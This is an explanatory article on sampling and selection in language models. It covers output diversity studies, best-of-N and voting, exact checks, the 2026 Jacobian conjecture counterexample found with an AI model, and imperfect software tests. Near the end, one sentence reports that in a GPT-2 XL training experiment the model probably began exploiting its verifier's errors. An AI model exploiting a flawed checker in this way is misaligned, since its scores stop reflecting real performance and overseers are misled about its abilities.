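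Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested this on poems, stories and jokes, with 30 outputs for each of 100 prompts per task. The table shows average diversity by the same embedding measure, where higher is better.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| One answer, then "another" repeatedly | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
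| The same, after step-by-step reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Verbalized sampling raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but simply asking for five answers produced 59% to 89% of the gain. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much as smaller ones. Users can also ask for answers with probabilities below a chosen limit. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lower limit gave more variety.

Quality changed little when Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the outputs. The standard version of verbalized sampling lowered the average score for stories from 59.3 to 56.5 and for jokes from 84.0 to 82.8. With step-by-step reasoning added, the scores were 57.4 and 83.0. People rated the outputs only for diversity, so the study doesn't show whether readers enjoyed the more varied texts as much. On a scale from 1 to 4, verbalized sampling raised the diversity rating from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems, from 2.74 to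 3.06 for stories and from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes.

If a program always returns the answer with the highest stated probability, many users may again get the same joke. Picking one of the five answers at random, or in proportion to the stated probabilities, preserves more variety.

### Measuring how similar the outputs are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 responses to each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a request was above 0.8, where 1 means identical embeddings. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

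These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar responses to the same request are when they express different ideas. Jiang and colleagues compared them with responses to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but they say in the current version of their paper that this is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the similarity of responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs were above 0.8. The original study's pairs were above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

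Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The rest included sculptors, pickpockets, trains and glaciers, and some responses offered several metaphors. Picking the most common main image by vote would produce a river almost every time, while picking a response at random would give about one reader in five something else.

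Rewording the request made the responses more varied, though not by every measure. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify. But many more responses were unclassifiable, and the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. They also didn't compare the models with human writers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might often choose that metaphor too.

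Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) compared models with people in *NoveltyBench*. They counted two answers as distinct only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, and trained a classifier to judge this. GPT-4o averaged 2.9 distinct answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.8. Smaller models were usually more varied. Gemma 2, for example, averaged 5.7 with 2 billion parameters and 3.0 with 27 billion. Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the requests themselves, and their answers were more varied than those of most leading models. When asked for a different answer with the earlier ones still in the conversation, the three models tested roughly matched the human variety, so they could produce other answers but rarely gave them first.

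More recent models show a similar pattern in stories. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum and user-written stories of 200 to 300 words that other users had liked. They generated stories from the same prompts with ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. A judge decided which of two stories had a plot more similar to that of a reference story.

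An automatic judge that agreed with people 82% of the time made most of these comparisons. When the reference and one option came from the same model, the judge chose that option 80% to 90% of the time for most models. When the reference and one option were written by people, it chose the human option only 30.8% of the time. A human story was usually closer to a model's story than to another human's. D K and Hatzel conclude that leading models converge on an average story. Raising the temperature and telling the models what to avoid did little to change this convergence.

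An average story can be closer to human stories than they are to one another. Suppose each human story is a point, and the points scatter independently around a centre at an average squared distance of $\sigma^2$. The average squared distance between two human stories is then $2\sigma^2$, twice that between a human story and the centre. Minimum Bayes risk selection is designed to pick a text near this centre. Such a text may be the best single guess at what a person would write, but producing it every time would lose the variety found in different people's stories.

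Other comparisons with people find less variety in model writing. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) cites work by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to standard creativity tests were more alike than people's. According to *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), the amount of new content each additional essay adds falls faster when models write the essays than when people do.

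### Tests of selection on creative writing

Few studies directly test selection rules on creative writing. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) tests selection by a reward model. The researchers trained the model on passages that professional writers had edited and rated. They used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to generate 100 first drafts, covering fiction, non-fiction and marketing, and 20 edited versions of each draft. They discarded the edits that scored below the first draft. Nine professional writers ranked the first draft, a random remaining edit and the highest-scored edit, with three writers judging each set.

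Experts gave the highest-scored edit an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the first draft. Reward selection can therefore improve writing in experts' judgment, at least with 20 candidates and a specialised scorer. An individual writer preferred the higher-scored of two versions only 55% of the time when the scores differed by less than half a point, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

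General reward models are less reliable judges of writing. Skywork, which is 93% accurate on a standard test of reward models, agreed with the preferred choice in only 60.5% of cases on the same paper's writing benchmark. In one part of the benchmark, it told human passages from AI ones with 90.3% accuracy, but when both passages were by people, it agreed with the experts only 34.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. A simple preference for typical text would not easily explain both results.

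Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests. Scores from reward models and language model judges correlated less well with the average human rating when the responses were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because correlations tend to shrink when quality varies less. But best-of-N has to choose among such responses whenever a request has many good answers.

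*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* did not test voting or minimum Bayes risk selection, and it measured the quality of each text, not how much the texts would vary from reader to reader. Choi and Li did not test ModeX on creative writing. It remains unclear whether readers would prefer a consensus story to one that a good reward model picked.

### Readers who prefer familiar text

One reply to these concerns is that readers often prefer familiar text. If so, typicality bias partly reflects what people actually like, and removing it could make the writing worse for them. D K and Hatzel cite studies in which evaluators found stories by leading models more pleasing than human ones. Variety isn't always useful either. *NoveltyBench* gives the example of someone asking which car to buy, for whom a consistent recommendation may be better than a different one each time.

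But raters usually judge a few responses to a request, so their ratings say little about how the tenth similar story would feel. *NoveltyBench* includes repetition in its score by assuming that a user who has read one answer asks for another with probability $s$. An answer that repeats an earlier one is worth nothing, and a new one is worth its quality $u_i$. For $k$ answers, the score is

$$\frac{1-s}{1-s^k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s^{i-1}\, \mathbf{1}[\text{answer } i \text{ is new}]\, u_i$$

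Suppose a model gives ten equivalent answers, each with a quality of 8 out of 10. A user who reads only one gets a value of 8. With $s = 0.8$, the score falls to 1.8, while ten different answers of the same quality would still score 8. In the experiments, larger Gemma and Llama models were better for users who wanted one answer, but their scores fell faster as $s$ increased. The score measures only what one person loses by asking again, not the loss to a magazine editor who receives the same story from a hundred different people.

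## Rare right answers that can be checked exactly

An exact check is a test that accepts only correct outputs. For example, a short calculation shows whether a number solves an equation, and a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Jokes have no exact check, because nobody can prove that one is better than another. When there is an exact check, the correct answer can be found even if it appears only once among the candidates.

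Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 1,000. Among 3,000 samples, the correct answer gets about three votes, while a wrong answer that the model gives 5% of the time gets about 150. A vote will almost never return the correct answer, and drawing more samples makes this even less likely. An exact check succeeds if at least one sample is correct, which has probability $1 - 0.999^{3000}$, or about 95%.

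In general, if each attempt succeeds with a small probability $q$, the number of attempts that keeps the risk of failure down to $\delta$ is about

$$N \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{q}$$

If each attempt has a probability $q = 0.001$ of being right, it takes about 3,000 attempts to reduce the risk of finding no right answer to 5%, and about 4,600 to reduce it to 1%. A program that checks each answer can also stop at the first success, which takes 1,000 attempts on average. If no answer passes the check, the program can report that it failed, while a vote always returns some answer.

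An exact check is a scorer with no error, so $\varepsilon$ is zero in Huang and colleagues' bound on the loss from best-of-N, $C/N + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. That leaves only $C/N$, which shrinks as $N$ grows, so drawing more samples can't cause overoptimisation.

### Coverage after the vote levels off

Coverage across a set of problems can keep rising over many samples because some problems are much harder than others. Suppose the share of problems with a success probability below $t$ is $t^{0.3}$, so very hard problems are fairly common. Coverage is then 23% with one sample, 56% with 10, 78% with 100, 89% with 1,000 and 94% with 10,000. At large $N$, each tenfold increase in samples halves the share of unsolved problems. If a correct answer needs a probability above 30% to be the most common one, a vote can solve at most 30% of these problems, no matter how many samples it uses.

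In the repeated-sampling experiments of 2024, coverage kept rising while the accuracy of voting and reward models levelled off. Ma and Zhang's 2026 tests on competition mathematics found that the gap remains in newer models, with coverage at 16 responses about nine points above the accuracy of voting.

In Komiyama and colleagues' data, GPT-OSS-20B solved the AIME problem in 14 of 85 attempts and the correct answer lost the vote, but an exact check would find it within 16 attempts about 94% of the time. A check can't help if the correct answer never appears. On another problem, 245 attempts failed, but that doesn't prove the correct answer would never appear. Even with a success rate of 1.2% per attempt, 245 failures in a row would happen 5% of the time.

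High coverage is useful only if there is a way to identify the correct answer. For example, on questions with four options, random guessing reaches 99% coverage with 16 samples.

### Checking a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

Some of the best problems for an exact check are conjectures that a single example can disprove. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) reports more than 15 counterexamples that GPT Pro helped find over 12 months, and notes that a proof of a general claim, unlike a counterexample, has to cover every case. The most famous conjecture disproved by a counterexample in 2026 was the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed in 1939.

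The conjecture concerns polynomial maps. In three dimensions, such a map turns three numbers into three others, each given by a polynomial in the original three. The map has nine partial derivatives, which measure how each output responds to a small change in each input and together form a 3×3 grid called the Jacobian matrix. If the determinant of this matrix is non-zero at a point, the map is reversible near that point. Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible and its inverse is also a polynomial map.

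In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the map, here with the variables renamed:

$$\begin{aligned}
F_1 &= (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\
F_2 &= y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\
F_3 &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z
\end{aligned}$$

To check it, we have to confirm that the determinant is a non-zero constant and that two different points have the same image. At the origin, the Jacobian matrix is

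$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its determinant is −2. Multiplying out the general determinant shows that every term containing a variable cancels, so it is −2 everywhere.

For the other condition, take the points $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ and $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$. The map sends the first to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. At the second, $1+xy$ and $4+3xy$ both equal $-\tfrac12$, so

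$$\begin{aligned}
F_1 &= -\tfrac{13}{16} + \tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14 \\
F_2 &= -\tfrac32 + \tfrac{39}{8} - \tfrac{27}{8} = 0 \\
F_3 &= 2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0
\end{aligned}$$

An inverse would have to send $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$ back to both points, which is impossible. The conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions, and in every higher dimension, because we can add variables that the map leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional case is still open.

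The proof checker Lean had verified the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by the time Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London woke up the next morning, he told Roytburg (2026) in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it independently with another proof checker, Isabelle/HOL, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

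### Why blind search would fail

Tao calls the verification extremely quick, but says that such a map looks "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". The map has degree seven, so its derivatives have degree at most six and the determinant has degree at most 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all except the constant one must vanish, which gives 1,329 equations. A polynomial of degree seven has only 120 coefficients, so the map's three polynomials have 360 in total, the figure given in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026). This count explains why the cancellation looks so surprising, but it doesn't prove that solutions are rare, since many of the equations may depend on each other.

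Only 16 of the map's 360 coefficients are non-zero. Even someone who knew this would have about $2.7 \times 10^{27}$ ways to choose which 16, before trying any values for them.

According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg was less impressed, saying that there are many polynomials and that machines, unlike people, can easily check them all. Although a machine can easily check one of these maps, it can't check $10^{27}$ of them. Sampling followed by an exact check works only if good candidates are far more common in the model's own distribution than in a blind search.

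### How Fable found it

Anthropic has published very little about the search. A footnote in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) mentions that the prompt included encouragement similar to the messages in another project, such as "keep going". According to The Next Web, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki cautioned that it was not a one-line prompt, and that finding such a counterexample takes real insight. Van den Essen (2026), who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, writes in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example.

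Fable may have tested many maps, derived this one from theory or done some of both, so it would be wrong to present the discovery as best-of-N. Anthropic describes the other project, on the Riemann zeta function, in more detail. Claude tried 650 ideas without success, then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran calculations and reviewed each other's work. No public evidence shows that the Jacobian search worked the same way. The Next Web also reports an OpenAI researcher's claim that an internal version of the company's Codex model found essentially the same map on its own. The map may therefore be less rare among the outputs of strong models than the count of equations suggests, but neither company has given a success rate.

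Mathematicians soon made the example easier to understand. Tao starts by multiplying a linear polynomial $L$ by a quadratic $Q$ to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, $L_1L_2L_3$, so it comes from three different pairs: $L_1$ with $L_2L_3$, $L_2$ with $L_1L_3$, and $L_3$ with $L_1L_2$. Tao adds a condition that keeps $L$ and $Q$ from sharing a root and fixes their scale. A small change to a pair then can't turn it into one of the other two, so multiplication is reversible near every pair even though three pairs give the same product. Restricting the cubics to a suitable three-dimensional set gives Fable's map, apart from a simple change of variables.

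Theory can narrow a search before any checking starts. *Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture* (2026) is about a conjecture on sending deliveries through a network without splitting any of them. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Pro an analysis of a known counterexample. The model reduced the search for more counterexamples on the same network to choosing three whole numbers, then produced several in one run that can be checked exactly.

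*Pierce-Birkhoff conjecture is false* (2026) describes a longer search by GPT and Claude agents, which looked for proofs and counterexamples in parallel and reviewed each other's arguments. An attempt to prove a related result supplied the criterion for a counterexample. Both cases relied on more than independent samples.

An exact check also doesn't explain why an answer is correct. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one can check the Jacobian example but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

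### Tests that miss some errors

A check is exact only if it covers every condition the answer must meet. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* mentions an AI disproof of another conjecture, the Connes rigidity conjecture, that is reportedly invalid because it uses a group that the conjecture excludes. Checking the rest of the argument would not reveal this error.

Testing a few cases can still be nearly as good as an exact check when those cases constrain all the others. Suppose we test the determinant of a degree-seven map at a random point, with each coordinate a whole number from 1 to a million. The determinant has degree at most 18, so if it isn't −2 everywhere, the chance that it equals −2 at that point is at most 18 in a million. Tests give no such guarantee for a computer program, which can work on every tested input and fail on the next.

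In the software-repair experiments, a candidate counted as a solution if it passed the project's tests. As a smaller example, suppose a model must write a program that finds the median of a list. The tests check that the program returns 2 for the list 3, 1, 2 and 5 for a list containing only 5. Correct programs make up 2% of the samples. Another 18% sort the list and return the middle item, or the later of the two middle items if the length is even. These programs pass both tests but return 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, whose median is 2.5. The rest fail the tests because they don't sort the list or have other bugs.

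One program in five passes the tests, but only a tenth of those are correct. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one passes, but doesn't raise the share of passing programs that are correct. A vote among the passing programs would be worse, because it would choose the common mistake. Adding the list 1, 2, 3, 4 to the tests solves the problem.

In general, let $q$ be the share of samples that are correct and $f$ the share that are wrong but pass. If every correct sample passes, the first one to pass is correct with probability

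$$\frac{q}{q+f}$$

The table shows how much this depends on the difficulty of the problem when one sample in 1,000 passes wrongly.

| Share of correct samples | Chance that the first to pass is correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 1% |

Tests that are almost perfect for easy problems can be nearly useless for hard ones. Even if the model can't solve a problem at all, there is a 95% chance that 3,000 samples will include a wrong program that passes. Measured coverage can therefore keep rising when true coverage doesn't, much as the winning score keeps rising in best-of-N.

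More tests help, but random ones may miss rare errors. A program that fails on 1% of inputs passes 100 random tests 37% of the time and 500 tests 0.7% of the time. A program that fails on one input in a million will almost certainly pass all 500. Rejecting correct programs is usually less harmful than accepting incorrect ones. If the tests reject half of the correct programs at random, the search needs about twice as many samples.

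### Training with and without verification

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* that verification can give a growing advantage in training. Their "verifier-free" methods learn by imitating an expert's correct solutions, so the theorem doesn't compare exact checks with voting.

A model may write up to $H$ tokens per problem. It earns nothing until it reaches the correct answer, then one point for every token left in the budget, so faster solutions earn more. The imitating method learns from $n$ expert solutions. The verifying method trains a verifier on $n$ of the model's own attempts, labelled with the points they earned, then trains the model to do well according to that verifier.

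The theorem has two conditions on the original model. Its solutions must vary a lot in how many tokens they need, and there must be a reasonable chance, $c$, that an attempt earns clearly more than the model's average. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the losses compared with a good expert are then

$$\text{imitation} \gtrsim \frac{H}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{verification} \lesssim \frac{H}{c\,n}$$

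In the worst case, imitation loses about $\sqrt{H}$ points if the training data grow in proportion to the token budget $H$, while the loss with verification stays roughly constant. Increasing both the token budget and the number of examples from 10,000 to 40,000 doubles imitation's worst-case loss from about 100 points to 200. But the maximum score grows even faster, so verification's guaranteed advantage shrinks as a share of that maximum.

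Setlur and colleagues also tested the idea with GPT-2 XL, a small, old language model. The model had to include a hidden sequence of five tokens anywhere in its response. When the token budget and the training data grew together, verification's advantage over imitation also grew, even when measured as a share of the maximum score. With the data fixed at 1,024 examples, the verifier became less accurate at large budgets, and the model probably began to exploit its errors. Imitation could also do better than verification when the original model's solutions varied little.
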